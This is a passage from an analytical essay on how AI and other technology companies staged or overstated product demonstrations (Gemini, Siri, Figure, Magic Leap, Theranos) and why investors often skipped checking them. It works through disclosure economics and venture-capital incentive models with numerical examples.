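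A year later, in October 2026, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра reported in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) that NEO was on sale for $20,000 but still ran under the control of an operator in a headset. In July, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, gave the alternative price as $499 a month and noted that letting operators see into people's homes raises doubts about privacy. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, described new hands that can sense touch and control their grip, but thought the robot still lacked the reliable autonomy needed for everyday chores.

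This kind of disclosure lets investors estimate what the human operators cost. If an operator costs $15 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription would cover about 33 hours of operator time, or roughly an hour a day, before 1X pays for the robot. The business therefore depends on how fast the operators' share of the work falls, and investors who know about the operators can ask for that figure every quarter. Nate's investors allegedly didn't know about its human workers, so they had no reason to ask for a similar figure.

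Most robot videos give viewers less information about how the robot is controlled. Token Runner, a small AI news site, checked ten of the manufacturers' own videos on one day in October for *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026). Three, all by the American company Figure, came with a statement that the robot was autonomous. One was partly labelled, five gave no indication, and the site couldn't check the tenth. None disclosed that a person was steering the robot. The sample is tiny, the labels are manufacturers' unverified claims, and a missing label doesn't mean there was an operator.

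### A conversation made from still pictures

Google introduced its Gemini models on 6 December 2023 with a video of about six minutes called *Hands-on with Gemini*. In it, a person draws a duck, hides a ball under one of several cups and plays rock-paper-scissors, while a computer voice comments immediately, as if watching through a camera.

The conversation in Google's film never took place. A Google spokesperson told Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, that the team had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts. In the film, for example, the model seems to recognise rock-paper-scissors from the hand movements alone. According to Google's post for developers, published with the film, the team showed it three photographs of hands, asked what they were doing and added a hint that it was a game, which made the puzzle much easier.

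Google disclosed in the video's YouTube description that it had reduced the delay and shortened the answers. Somebody who read this would have pictured a real conversation with the pauses cut out, and would have had no reason to suspect that the demonstration used photographs and typed hints. Google disclosed more in its developer post, but the investors and journalists who watched the video were unlikely to look for it.

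Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's technical leaders, answered that all the prompts and outputs were real, only shortened, and that the film illustrated what people might build with the model. By his account, it was a concept video assembled from genuine outputs. That would have been fair if Google had called it one, but "hands-on" doesn't suggest a concept video. The main evidence of how Google made the film comes from the company itself, so nobody seriously disputes it. The remaining argument is over whether viewers had fair notice. By 2025, the concept had become a product that let people point a phone camera at something and talk to Gemini about it.

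Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 5.3% the day after the launch, adding more than $80 billion to its market value. They fell about 1.4% the following day, after Olson's column had come out. Ten months earlier, in February 2023, a much smaller mistake had apparently cost the company more. An advertisement for Bard, Google's first public chatbot, showed it claiming that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. Another telescope had done so in 2004. Reuters reported the error on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% that day, wiping out about $100 billion.

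The comparison fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a sensible investor's estimate changes much more after a failure on the presenter's own task than after a success. Anyone could check the claim about the telescope, and an error in an advertisement suggests that the product makes many others. But share prices are imprecise evidence of a demonstration's effect, because they also respond to other news. On the day Alphabet's shares fell after the Bard error, investors were also reacting to Microsoft's launch of a rival AI search engine and an underwhelming Google presentation in Paris. In December, Google published strong test results for Gemini along with the film, and technology shares rose generally, so the film may have added billions to Alphabet's value or nothing.

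A product video can mislead even when no AI is involved. The truck company Nikola, for example, filmed a prototype that seemed to be driving but was rolling downhill. Editing can be harder to spot in an AI demonstration, because a shortened pause or a missing prompt leaves nothing odd on the screen. Critics also called the 2024 launch videos for Devin, a coding agent, misleading.

### Siri before it was ready

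At its keynote in June 2024, Apple presented a new version of its voice assistant, Siri, that could draw on a user's messages and emails. In the recorded presentation, an Apple manager asks when her mother's flight is landing. Siri finds the flight in her email, checks its progress and answers questions about their lunch plans and the journey from the airport. Apple's shares rose 7% the next day to a record, although the new Siri was only one of many AI features it had announced. That autumn Apple advertised the personalised Siri on television to sell the iPhone 16.

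In March 2025, Apple admitted that the features would take longer than it had thought and withdrew the advertisement. John Gruber, a writer who has followed the company for decades, then pointed out that Apple had demonstrated other AI features to journalists in person but had never let anyone outside the company see these ones work. He felt he should have noticed this at the time, and concluded that the keynote had shown a concept video.

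Two senior Apple executives, Craig Federighi and Greg Joswiak, rejected this in interviews that June, saying the company had filmed real, working software. They said it made too many errors to release, so Apple had decided to rebuild it on a different design. But two months earlier, the journalist Wayne Ma had reported, citing sources, that the keynote surprised members of the Siri team because they had never seen a working version of some of what it showed.

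Both accounts could be partly true, since one group could have had a prototype that the rest of the team hadn't seen. Bloomberg reported that a Siri manager had told staff that the features failed as much as a third of the time. A film crew would soon get a good take from software that works two times in three, but it would be too unreliable to use for meeting someone at an airport. On this reading, Apple filmed something real and badly misjudged how long it would take to make it reliable. If Ma's sources are right about every part of the demonstration, Apple presented a plan as a product. Outsiders can't tell from the recording which of these happened.

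Customers and shareholders both sued Apple over the delay. In March 2025, customers alleged in a federal court in California that Apple had sold them phones by promoting features that did not exist. Three months later, shareholders alleged that Apple had no working prototype when it gave the presentation and had misled them about how soon the features would arrive. They also noted that the shares had lost nearly a quarter of their value, around $900 billion, since the previous December. Most of that loss can't be due to Siri, because Apple makes most of its phones in Asia and new American tariffs had hit it hard that spring.

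The closest thing to an outside finding came in April 2025, when the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's own watchdog, concluded that Apple's website had given the impression that the new Siri features were already available. It recommended changing the claims, and Apple agreed to do so, though it disagreed with some of the findings. The watchdog reviewed Apple's advertising and did not examine whether the software in the keynote had been real. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next AI models would be based on Gemini models, and promised the more personalised Siri for later that year.

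### One robot or a fleet?

Figure, a robot maker that labels its videos as autonomous, announced an agreement in January 2024 to put its humanoid robots to work at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It later released videos of them placing metal parts into a fixture for welding. How much work the robots were doing off camera is disputed, though nobody has shown that the videos were fake.

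Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, described a "fleet" of robots carrying out "end-to-end operations" at BMW. When Fortune magazine asked BMW about this in April 2025, a spokesman said that only one robot worked at any one time, that its single job was loading parts, and that for months it had practised outside production hours. Adcock called the article false and misleading and said he had hired lawyers to pursue it.

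Figure published its own numbers that November, when it retired the robots. It said they had worked ten-hour weekday shifts and loaded more than 90,000 parts over about 1,250 hours, contributing to the production of more than 30,000 cars. BMW later gave the same totals and described the project as a pilot.

The numbers cover real factory work that a customer has confirmed, which is more than most humanoid robot companies could offer at the time. But 1,250 hours is 125 ten-hour weekday shifts, or about six months' work by one robot doing one task, and much of it came after Fortune's article. "Fleet" therefore looks like an overstatement, although Figure might reply that it kept several robots at the plant and rotated them. Terms such as "deployment" and "commercial customer" also have no fixed meaning, so a company can use them for a trial without saying anything plainly false.

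The description mattered because Figure was raising large sums. It raised $675 million in February 2024, a month after announcing the BMW agreement, at a valuation of about $2.6 billion. By the time Fortune published its article, the company was reportedly seeking another $1.5 billion at a valuation of $39.5 billion. In September 2025 it announced raising more than $1 billion at a post-money valuation of $39 billion, about fifteen times the February 2024 valuation. The investors may have seen the shift records and decided that one reliable robot was enough, or they may have cared more about the newer model Figure was developing. In any case, BMW's public account of the project didn't prevent the round.

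## What changes when a demonstration is held behind closed doors?

Outsiders uncovered much of the staging in public demonstrations, for instance by spotting an operator's hand in a Tesla video or by asking BMW what Figure's robots really did. They rarely get that chance with a closed-door demonstration, because the company picks the viewers and usually has them promise to keep quiet.

Companies often have honest reasons for holding demonstrations in private. In many countries, a company can lose the right to patent an invention by showing it publicly before applying, but not by showing it confidentially. Openly demonstrating a program that finds security holes could help criminals. A company with an unfinished design may not want competitors to copy it, or customers to stop buying the current model and wait. Some private demos, including those of DeepMind's software and GPT-4, showed capabilities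 that turned out to be real.

Secrecy weakens the evidence from a demonstration, even when it is well meant. A company has no reason to invite the expert most likely to find a flaw, and the people it invites can't compare what they saw. If a robot folds a shirt for one fund and drops it for another, the second fund quietly declines to invest, and outsiders hear only about the successful demonstration.

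Suppose a weak product would win over one fund in ten, and a strong product four in ten. If the company shows a weak product to twenty funds, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one invests is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A strong product would almost certainly find a backer too. So an outsider who was 20% confident that the product was strong should be only about 22% confident after reading that a fund has invested. If she knew that the company had approached only one fund and that the fund had invested, she could be 50% confident. The number of refusals matters a great deal, but companies don't announce it. Funds do gossip, so the real effect is probably smaller, but a fund that keeps to its agreement can't share its technical reasons for refusing.

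### Should investors treat secrecy as bad news?

The economists Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, 1981) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*, 1981) argued that buyers should assume the worst about a seller who stays silent.

Suppose companies are worth anything from nothing to $100 million, with every value equally likely. Each company knows its own value and can prove it for free. If they all stayed silent, investors would pay the average, $50 million, for any of them. But then every company worth more than $50 million would prove it. The silent ones would be worth $25 million on average, so those worth between $25 million and $50 million would prove their value too. This continues until the only companies left are the worthless ones, which gain nothing by proving their value. By this argument, if a company won't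 let anyone test its robot, investors should assume the robot would fail.

The argument weakens when proof is expensive, as Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Say that proving its value would cost each company $20 million, because competitors would learn something useful. A company worth t (in millions of dollars) keeps t − 20 if it proves its value. If every company worth less than t stays silent, investors will pay t ÷ 2 for a silent one. The company on the borderline gets the same either way:

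t − 20 = t ÷ 2, so t = 40

Companies worth less than $40 million stay silent, and investors pay $20 million for each one. Silence is still bad news, but it no longer means a company is worthless. If proof cost $50 million or more, no company would offer it, and investors would learn nothing from silence.

In practice, some companies have valuable secrets and others only say they do. Suppose that 50 companies out of 100 have secrets too valuable to reveal, that the other 50 could prove their value for free, and that investors can't tell which is which. All 50 companies with secrets stay silent, and they are worth $50 million on average. Of the others, only those worth less than the going price for a silent company, p, stay silent. There are p ÷ 2 of them, worth p ÷ 2 on average. The price is the average over both groups:

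p = (50 × 50 + (p ÷ 2) × (p ÷ 2)) ÷ (50 + p ÷ 2), so p ≈ 41

A company worth $10 million with no secret to protect could therefore sell itself for $41 million by pretending to have one. If only one company in ten had a real secret, the price would drop to about $24 million, because bad companies can hide behind secrecy only when enough good companies have an honest reason for it.

Investors can't look up what share of secretive companies have something worth hiding, but they can ask what a particular secret protects. A robot maker might reasonably refuse to explain how the robot's hand works. Letting a visitor bring her own shirts and count the failures would give away much less, so she should worry more if the company refuses that. Sometimes, though, the valuable secret is that the task can be done at all, and a company that fears starting a race with competitors would want to hide its success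 rate too. Even then, an investor who has signed a confidentiality agreement already knows that secret, and the company can let her test the product without revealing how it works.

### Magic Leap

Rony Abovitz founded Magic Leap to make glasses that would place computer images in the real world, such as a cartoon robot seeming to stand behind the sofa. His previous company, Mako Surgical, which made robots that guided surgeons' hands, sold for about $1.65 billion in 2013. In an interview for Voices of VR's *Magic Leap's Origin Story & Goal of "Neurologically-True Reality"*, he recalled that nobody believed what Mako's robot could do until they came in and put a hand on it. Magic Leap had a similar reason to show its work in person, because a video on a flat screen can't show whether an image has real depth.

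Magic Leap showed early viewers a refrigerator-sized machine it called the Beast. 9to5Google's *Google-backed Magic Leap's first product is reportedly very similar to Microsoft HoloLens* describes how it worked. Viewers looked through a fixed stand at a transparent, partly reflective surface. The machine projected images onto that surface through motorised lenses that refocused rapidly, which made the images seem to be at different distances.

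By all accounts, Magic Leap's private demonstration was impressive. Benedict Evans ranked seeing the company's technology with seeing the first iPhone. He worked for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that had invested in Magic Leap, but there's no particular reason to doubt that he meant it.

Magic Leap hoped to fit the same effect into a pair of glasses using a "fiber scanning display", a projector about as big as a piece of spaghetti. Many investors backed the company expecting this technology to appear in a small consumer device, according to TechSpot. Magic Leap couldn't get the display to work well enough, so it shelved the technology and turned to a more conventional design with flat, layered lenses.

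The Beast would have looked equally good whether or not the tiny projector would ever work. An investor who saw it had good evidence that Magic Leap understood how to produce convincing depth, but almost none about whether anyone could shrink the equipment. She could recognize this without suspecting a trick if she noticed that the machine wasn't the product.

Later investors saw something closer to a product. *Magic Leap CEO Responds to Hype-Bursting Report That Its Tech Is Subpar* (Hackett, 2016) describes a helmet-sized device, wired to a desktop computer, that Magic Leap apparently showed to investors such as Google and Alibaba before they put in another $793 million. A reporter who tried it found the images jittery and blurry. If the investors saw the same thing, they invested knowing how far the company still had to go, so the Beast alone can't explain all the investment.

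| Date | What happened | Reported valuation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Google led a $542 million round | Undisclosed |
| December 2015 | Magic Leap authorised a round of up to $827 million | $3.7 billion or $4.33 billion |
| 2016 | The round raised $793 million, for a total of $1.4 billion | $4.5 billion |
| August 2018 | The first headset went on sale | About $6 billion |
| April 2020 | Magic Leap laid off 700 people | About $450 million by mid-year |

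The two valuations for December 2015 come from research firms that had read the same company documents. Primack (2015), in *Google-backed Magic Leap Raising $827 Million*, suggests the higher one included shares the company had authorised but perhaps not yet issued. Magic Leap declined to comment, so outsiders couldn't even be sure of its valuation to within $600 million.

The public mostly had to judge Magic Leap's technology from videos. In March 2015, the company released one in which an office worker fights off invading robots, with the caption "This is a game we're playing around the office right now." The game did not exist at the time. Weta Workshop, a film-effects studio, had made the whole video, and TechSpot reported that Magic Leap also used it to recruit staff. Magic Leap labelled an April 2016 video more carefully, stating that it had filmed it through its own technology with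 no special effects, as Engadget's *'Reality' of Magic Leap could be further away than we thought* (2016) noted. Geo Week News' *Magic Leap's Mixed-Reality Revolution Could be Pure Hype* (2016) reported that very few journalists had been able to test the technology themselves.

In December 2016, Reed Albergotti of The Information revealed the effects studio's role, the abandoned projector and the blurry helmet. Abovitz also showed him a prototype the size of ordinary glasses, but didn't switch it on. The display specialist Karl Guttag saw the report as confirming, from the business side, what he had been arguing on technical grounds. In his post *Magic Leap* (2016), he welcomed readers who had come to his blog from Albergotti's article. A company can leave sceptical experts like Guttag off the guest list, and he had to work from outside.

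Abovitz replied that engineering requires trade-offs and that companies always build test rigs before products. He disputed that his device was no better than Microsoft's HoloLens headset, saying that its images had more depth. He promised that sceptics could try the product themselves when it came out. In the later interview he described the company as trying to solve an almost impossibly hard problem, how to feed the brain light in the form it evolved to handle. He said he had turned down an easier design that might have been worth billions, a closed headset that shows the wearer a video of the room.

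This is a fair defence of the research, since Magic Leap was trying something difficult and abandoning a component that doesn't work is ordinary engineering. But it doesn't excuse the caption on the 2015 video, which described a game being played and gave viewers no hint that they were watching film effects.

Magic Leap unveiled its headset in December 2017 but revealed so little that Guttag, in *Magic Leap One* (2017), called the event a "teaser". The company began selling the headset in August 2018 for $2,295. A review that Technion's *Magic Leap* reposted called it a flawed glimpse of amazing potential. The Information later reported that the company sold about 6,000 in the first six months. Abovitz left after the layoffs of 2020, and by then the company had reportedly lost more than 90% of its peak value. Abovitz says, however, that Brainlab, a German medical company, has the technology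 at a few hundred sites for brain and spine surgery.

### Theranos

When the 2016 report came out, people in the technology business were asking whether Magic Leap was "the next Theranos", according to Kokalitcheva (2016) in *Data Sheet*. Both companies were secretive and had raised huge sums on private demonstrations, but viewers of Magic Leap's Beast saw images that the Beast produced, while the machine in the room at Theranos often didn't produce the test results.

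Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a finger-prick. In 2010, the company signed contracts with the pharmacy chain Walgreens and the supermarket chain Safeway. The SEC (2018) alleged that Holmes told Walgreens the company's analyser could perform about 90% of the tests that a large central laboratory could. Theranos's clinical laboratory never used that analyser, the miniLab, to test patients' samples.

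By the summer of 2013, the launch in Walgreens stores was weeks away and the miniLab wasn't ready. Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, asked engineers to modify other manufacturers' machines to accept tiny samples. Staff pricked the fingers of visiting Walgreens executives in a room containing Theranos's own machines, then allegedly ran some of the tests on the modified machines. Holmes also led the executives past rows of miniLabs that employees had placed in the clinical laboratory on her instructions.

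Investors got similar treatment. *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), an appeals court opinion, describes VIP guests sitting with a Theranos device that they believed was testing their blood. The device was running a "null protocol" while employees secretly ran some of the samples on other companies' equipment. The guests could have received accurate results from that equipment, but as with Nate's contractors, those results would not have shown that the product worked.

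Some investors tried the service in a Walgreens store with a doctor's order. This should have been a much better demonstration, since the doctor had chosen the blood tests. But the SEC alleges that Holmes told employees to strike out any tests they couldn't do from a finger-prick, so the investors saw only the part of the order that suited Theranos.

Theranos listed more than 200 tests for patients. It ran at most 12 of them on its own device and another 50 to 60 on modified machines. It ran the rest on standard laboratory equipment or sent them to outside labs. According to Fortune (2016), PFM, a hedge fund that invested in Theranos and later sued, said Balwani had told the fund in January 2014 that Theranos's own technology handled between 99% and 99.9% of requests.

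The investors' binders also contained reports that praised the technology and bore the logos of drug companies. Holmes admitted adding logos, including Pfizer's. Pfizer had looked at Theranos years earlier, and a Pfizer representative testified that he had found its answers to technical questions evasive and that the two companies had no meaningful dealings after 2008. Pfizer was one of the few viewers able to judge the science and did not pursue the technology, yet investors years later took its logo for an endorsement. They might have avoided large losses if they had called Pfizer to check.

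Theranos raised more than $700 million between late 2013 and 2015. The Walton family, heirs to the Walmart fortune, put in $150 million, Rupert Murdoch $125 million and the DeVos family $100 million, according to Fortune (2018). Lisa Peterson, who helped manage the DeVos money, testified that Holmes had sought out very rich families because larger investment firms might press her to take the company public, Bloomberg reported. That may have been her reason, but the choice also brought in investors who were less likely to have a laboratory scientist on staff.

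The DeVos family had considered investing $50 million in Theranos and doubled the amount after visiting the company, where a family member had a blood test, according to The Almanac. Peterson's firm didn't hire medical or regulatory experts. "We didn't think we needed it," she testified, according to Salon's *Theranos' Elizabeth Holmes accused of bilking Betsy DeVos' family* (2021). She also told the court that asking too many questions about the Walgreens partnership might have meant that "we wouldn't be invited back to invest", Financial Advisor reported. She denied failing to do her homework, saying that she had received satisfactory answers which later turned out to be wrong.

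An investor who worries about losing her invitation will tend to ask questions that the company can answer comfortably. If the company is lying, its answers will still satisfy her.

Investigating the technology beforehand didn't necessarily help, though. Safeway's former chief executive testified that his company had spent at least 100 hours doing so before signing. It then spent more than $350 million on the deal, including refitting nearly 1,000 stores, according to Fortune (2021). Holmes's lawyers pointed out that both retailers had consulted experts at leading medical institutions. When Safeway's top lawyer later asked about rumoured technical problems, Holmes and Balwani allegedly replied that there were no problems. Experts can assess only what a company lets them examine, and at Theranos they crucially needed to know which machine had tested the blood.

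Some of the alleged lies had nothing to do with technology. Theranos told investors it expected more than $100 million in revenue for 2014, but recorded little more than $100,000. A company doesn't need to misstate its sales to protect an invention, and an investor with no scientific training could have asked for bank statements.

Separate juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of defrauding investors, and the appeals court upheld the convictions in February 2025. Misleading demonstrations were only one of seven kinds of deception in the indictment, so the verdicts don't show how much the demonstrations contributed.

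Magic Leap and Theranos failed their investors in different ways. An investor who took apart the Beast, Magic Leap's refrigerator-sized working machine, would have found roughly what the company had described. Her mistake would have been to assume that glasses would follow. At Theranos, an investor who followed her blood sample might well have found it being tested on another company's analyser.

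### A device that may not exist

On 1 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX had shown investors a prototype of a handheld AI device before selling its shares to the public. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had absorbed his AI company, xAI, earlier in the year. According to a summary of the report in *SpaceX showed investors an AI device before IPO; Musk denies it* (Riley, 2026), the device was slimmer than an iPhone and had its own operating system built around xAI's technology. SpaceX reportedly warned the investors that the project was at an early stage, the design could change and the device might never go on sale.

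Musk called the report "utterly false" without specifying what was false. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX reportedly showed investors an AI device prototype* (2026), either the newspaper's sources were wrong or SpaceX was backing away from something it had pitched only weeks earlier. Musk may also have been objecting to one part of the story, such as the description of the device.

If the report is right, SpaceX was more careful than Magic Leap was with its video, because it told investors the device was an experiment. But the public knows of the warnings only through the same anonymous sources as the rest of the story. Outsiders can't tell whether the device works, or even whether anyone showed it to investors. Shares in Qualcomm, which supposedly makes its chip, still rose by about 3% on the news.

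## Why do experienced investors pay without checking?

Rich families supplied much of Theranos's money, but professional venture funds backed Nate and Magic Leap. Investors who decide quickly usually argue that a fund loses far more by missing one great company than by backing a bad one, and that great companies won't wait while an investor checks. This argument can justify skipping a month of tests, but it is a much weaker reason to skip a test that takes an afternoon.

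### A few winners pay for everything else

An investor who puts $1 million into a company can lose at most $1 million. If she turns the company down and its shares rise fiftyfold, she misses a gain of $49 million. Such companies are rare, and venture funds depend on them.

Dixon (2015), in *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital*, used records from Horsley Bridge, a firm that had invested in hundreds of venture funds since 1985. About 6% of the funds' investments produced about 60% of their returns. The best funds lost money on their investments more often than good funds did, but made up for it with their biggest successes, which returned almost 70 times the money on average, compared with about 20 times at the good funds. This suggests the best funds take bolder bets, but it doesn't show that they check less. A fund can back speculative research and still check whether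 the demonstration was real.

*Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) reports results that Correlation Ventures, an investment firm, collected from more than 21,000 financings between 2004 and 2013. Of these, 65% returned less than the investors had put in, and only 4% returned ten times the money or more. Levine, a venture capitalist, calculated that an average fund that put $100 million into 20 companies would get back about $206 million before fees. Almost half of that would come from companies that returned at least tenfold, and such a fund would hold an average of only 0.8 of them. *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven't Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) reports that the pattern had barely changed when Correlation repeated the analysis five years later.

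Investors recently saw how large a gain they might miss in AI. Fortune reports that the venture firm Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion stake in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Scott Shane, a professor of entrepreneurship who also helps run a small venture fund, thinks investors draw the wrong lesson from such cases. In *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (CFA Institute, 2026), he imagines 100 investments of $1 million each. Sixty return nothing, 25 return 1.8 times the money, ten return 5 times, four return 18 times and one returns 50 times. He calculates that reducing failures by a tenth would raise after-tax returns by roughly 10% or more, several times the gain from increasing the number of 50-fold winners by a tenth.

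The outcomes he lists add up to $217 million, not the $260 million he gives. If six of the 60 failures returned 1.8 times the money instead, the total would rise by about 5% before tax. A 10% higher return from all five big winners would raise it by almost 6%, so avoiding failures and finding winners matter about equally in his example. But Shane also argues that a fund can screen out obvious duds without screening out any winners. If he is right, a fund that checks loses a winner only when the company gets tired of waiting.

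### When does a check pay for itself?

Suppose a fund can buy 5% of an AI company for $50 million. The company will later issue shares to other investors, which will dilute the fund's stake to 3.5%. The company has a 5% chance of one day being worth $50 billion, and otherwise it will be worth nothing.

expected payout = 5% × 3.5% × $50 billion = $87.5 million

expected gain = $87.5 million − $50 million = $37.5 million

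The fund will lose everything 19 times out of 20, and it is still a good bet.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the technology is real, and that the company can't succeed unless it is. A perfect check would save the fund its $50 million in the other 70% of cases. That saving is worth $35 million on average, so the expected gain rises to $72.5 million. But a rival may buy the stake while the fund is checking:

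expected gain with a check = $72.5 million × chance of keeping the deal

Testing first beats $37.5 million only if the fund's chance of keeping the deal is above about 52%. If a month of tests would give a rival an even chance of taking the deal, the fund does slightly better by investing without testing.

The result depends heavily on how likely the investor already thinks it is that the technology is real. The table varies that probability and keeps the example's one-in-six chance of success for a company with real technology.

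| Chance the technology is real | Expected gain without a check | Expected gain with a perfect check, if the deal waits | Chance of keeping the deal needed to justify the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $125 million | $145 million | 86% |
| 30% | $37.5 million | $72.5 million | 52% |
| 18% | $2.5 million | $43.5 million | 6% |
| 12% | −$15 million | $29 million | Any chance at all |

An investor who puts the chance at 30% can defend skipping a slow check. If she puts it at 18%, she should check even if doing so will almost certainly lose her the deal. Few people can tell an 18% chance from a 30% chance, and she may be justifying her decision not to check with an estimate that came partly from a demonstration she could not verify.

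The size of the potential payoff also matters. If the company could reach only $25 billion, the fund would lose money on average by investing without checking.

The example's 5% chance of a $50 billion company, which would return 35 times the money, is optimistic by historical standards. According to an unsigned memo, *the tail that wags the dog*, 1% of the financings in Correlation's data returned about 20 times the money and 0.5% returned 50 times or more, so at most about 1.5% returned 35 times or more. But the example also leaves out modest successes, and its average payout of 1.75 times the money is a little less than the 2.06 times in Levine's average fund.

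Checks don't have to be perfect or slow, either. Suppose the investor asks for one task of her own choosing, with the same pass rates as before: 95% for a real product and 20% for a sham. If she invests only after a pass, her expected gain is about $62 million, so a single task gives her roughly 70% of the benefit of a perfect check. To justify skipping it, she would have to think that asking for an afternoon would lose her the deal about four times in ten. (If hidden workers could do the task, as at Nate, the test would be worth much less.)

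So if investors skip even the afternoon, lack of time can't be the whole explanation.

### Racing other funds

How long a company will wait depends partly on what other investors do. Suppose two funds want the same $50 million stake and either could run the perfect check. If both check, or both rush, each has an even chance of getting the deal. If only one checks, the other gets it. The first fund's expected gains are then:

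| | The rival checks | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| The fund checks | $36.25 million | Nothing |
| The fund rushes | $37.5 million | $18.75 million |

When two funds compete to invest, each gains more by rushing than by checking, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush, and each expects to make about half of what it would have made if both had checked. The temptation to rush is stronger with more than two funds.

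*Due Diligence Dilemma* (2025), by the law professors Yifat Aran and Nizan Geslevich Packin, describes a similar trap in venture capital. Funds have to invest fast, but employees, customers and other investors expect them to have checked the company carefully. When money is plentiful, funds compete for founders' goodwill as well as on price. A fund that founders consider slow or suspicious may not hear about the next good company, so funds benefit from being known as "founder-friendly". A fund can improve its relationship with a founder by asking about her vision, but it risks damaging that relationship if it asks to see her accounts.

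This could explain why an investor might skip a test that takes only an afternoon. Asking for it suggests that she doesn't trust the founder. Lisa Peterson, whose firm managed the DeVos family's money, had a similar worry about asking Theranos too many questions.

Investors may then be tempted to leave the awkward questions to somebody else. Aran and Packin trace the term "proxy due diligence" to Bill Gurley of the venture firm Benchmark, who warned in 2016 that new investors might assume a company was good because well-known funds already owned part of it. A fund that rushed to win the deal has done little checking that later investors can rely on, and it is unlikely to tell them so.

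FTX, once the world's third-largest cryptocurrency exchange by volume, raised more than $2 billion from investors, including $214 million from the venture firm Sequoia Capital. It went bankrupt in November 2022 with an estimated $8 billion of customers' money missing. FTX lacked proper bookkeeping, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research, whose close ties to the exchange created serious conflicts of interest. Sequoia said its checks had been rigorous, but it had not uncovered the problems in FTX's ties to Alameda.

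FTX is good evidence that famous investors can miss basic problems, but weaker evidence that they relied on each other. Aran and Packin say only that the rush of 2021 "likely" pushed Sequoia's team towards trusting reputations and other investors. At least one investor, the hedge fund Tiger Global, hired the consultancy Bain to examine the company before investing $38 million and still missed the fraud.

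FTX also differs from the AI cases because its product worked. An investor could have opened an account, chosen her own trades and watched them go through. She would have needed to see the company's financial records to find the missing money.

### How much do investors check?

The best-known figures come from the survey by Gompers and colleagues. Venture firms reported spending an average of 118 hours on due diligence for each investment, calling ten references and taking 83 days to close. Firms that specialised in information technology reported 76 hours and 59 days. Seventy-six hours is about two weeks' work for one person, and it has to cover the founders, market, contracts and finances as well as the technology. In the same survey, 44% of respondents said they often made decisions on gut feeling. Some firms sent companies an offer before formal due diligence began, to secure the deal.

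These figures are dated, since Gompers and colleagues ran the survey between November 2015 and March 2016. Investors may also have overstated how careful they were.

Fu and Taylor (2024), in *Due Diligence and the Allocation of Venture Capital*, used anonymous location data from mobile phones, rather than investors' memories, to detect when staff from a fund or a start-up visited the other's offices in the 18 months before an investment. They covered about 22,000 American deals between January 2018 and January 2023, and counted only lead investors because, they say, the others typically do little or no due diligence.

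The data show no meeting in 95% of the deals, but they miss video calls, meetings in restaurants and many phones, so the share of investors who never met the company may be lower. In the remaining deals, the investor and the start-up spent an average of 32 hours together. When twice as many rival funds were meeting the start-up each month, the investor spent about 13% fewer hours there. Investors whose staff were each handling twice as many deals spent about 22% fewer hours there.

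This supports the idea of a race, although a 13% cut is far from not checking at all. Rivalry may not be the cause, because popular companies might need less scrutiny or hold more of their meetings by video.

Fu and Taylor also found that deals with fewer hours of meetings had more varied results, but generally not worse ones on average. But they measured success by how much a company's valuation rose by its next funding round, so a sham that also fooled the next investor would count as a success. In their main estimate, doubling the hours spent on due diligence is worth about 6% of the sum invested.

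On a $50 million investment, that is $3 million. In the worked example, a gain that small would justify the extra hours only if the fund had at least a 93% chance of keeping the deal. A perfect check of the technology was worth $35 million. The $3 million and $35 million figures come from different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an investor worried about a demonstration would gain more from one decisive test than from another week of meetings.

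According to Walker (2025), in *VCs Are Spending More Time on Diligence Not Less*, the AI boom hasn't made investors more careless. Walker works for Carta, whose administrative software more than 2,000 American venture funds use, and he looked at how quickly those funds invested their money. The median fund normally invests about 20% of its money a year. Funds raised in 2020 and 2021 had invested 60% within two years, but more recent funds, including those raised in 2025, have been slower.

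Walker infers that investors are checking more, but he measured only their spending, and a fund might spend slowly because it can't get into the deals it wants. His figures also describe the typical fund, while much of the money goes into a few huge rounds. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that AI companies took 82.7% of the $515.8 billion invested in American venture deals in the first three quarters of 2026. The median fund could be investing slowly while the investors in the largest AI rounds rush.

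### Other people's money

Fund managers' pay can also make checking less attractive. A common arrangement gives them 2% of the fund each year, plus 20% of any profits (carried interest). The managers of a $500 million fund would collect $10 million a year in fees no matter how its companies performed. If they invest the fund quickly, they can raise the next one sooner and collect fees on both.

Carried interest gives managers a reason to care about results, but they share only in a fund's profits, not its losses. Suppose a fund's other investments have broken even, and its manager puts its last $50 million into the AI company from the worked example, this time with only a 2% chance of success. The bet loses $15 million on average. If it succeeds, the fund makes a profit of $1.7 billion and the manager gets a fifth of it. His expected reward is $6.8 million, because he loses no carried interest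 if the company fails. If the fund were already well in profit, a loss would reduce his share too, and he would have a better reason to check.

Managers can also benefit long before anyone knows whether the technology works. If the next round values the company at $3 billion before the new money, the fund can report its $50 million stake as worth $150 million. That looks good to potential investors in the manager's next fund. The investment firm TDK Ventures, quoted by Fu and Taylor, recalls that in 2021 funds cut corners partly to get into sought-after deals and look good to their own investors. It also says they often assumed that somebody else had already checked.

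However, managers with poor results struggle to raise another fund. Aran and Packin consider this an important constraint on managers, although it works slowly when funds last ten years.

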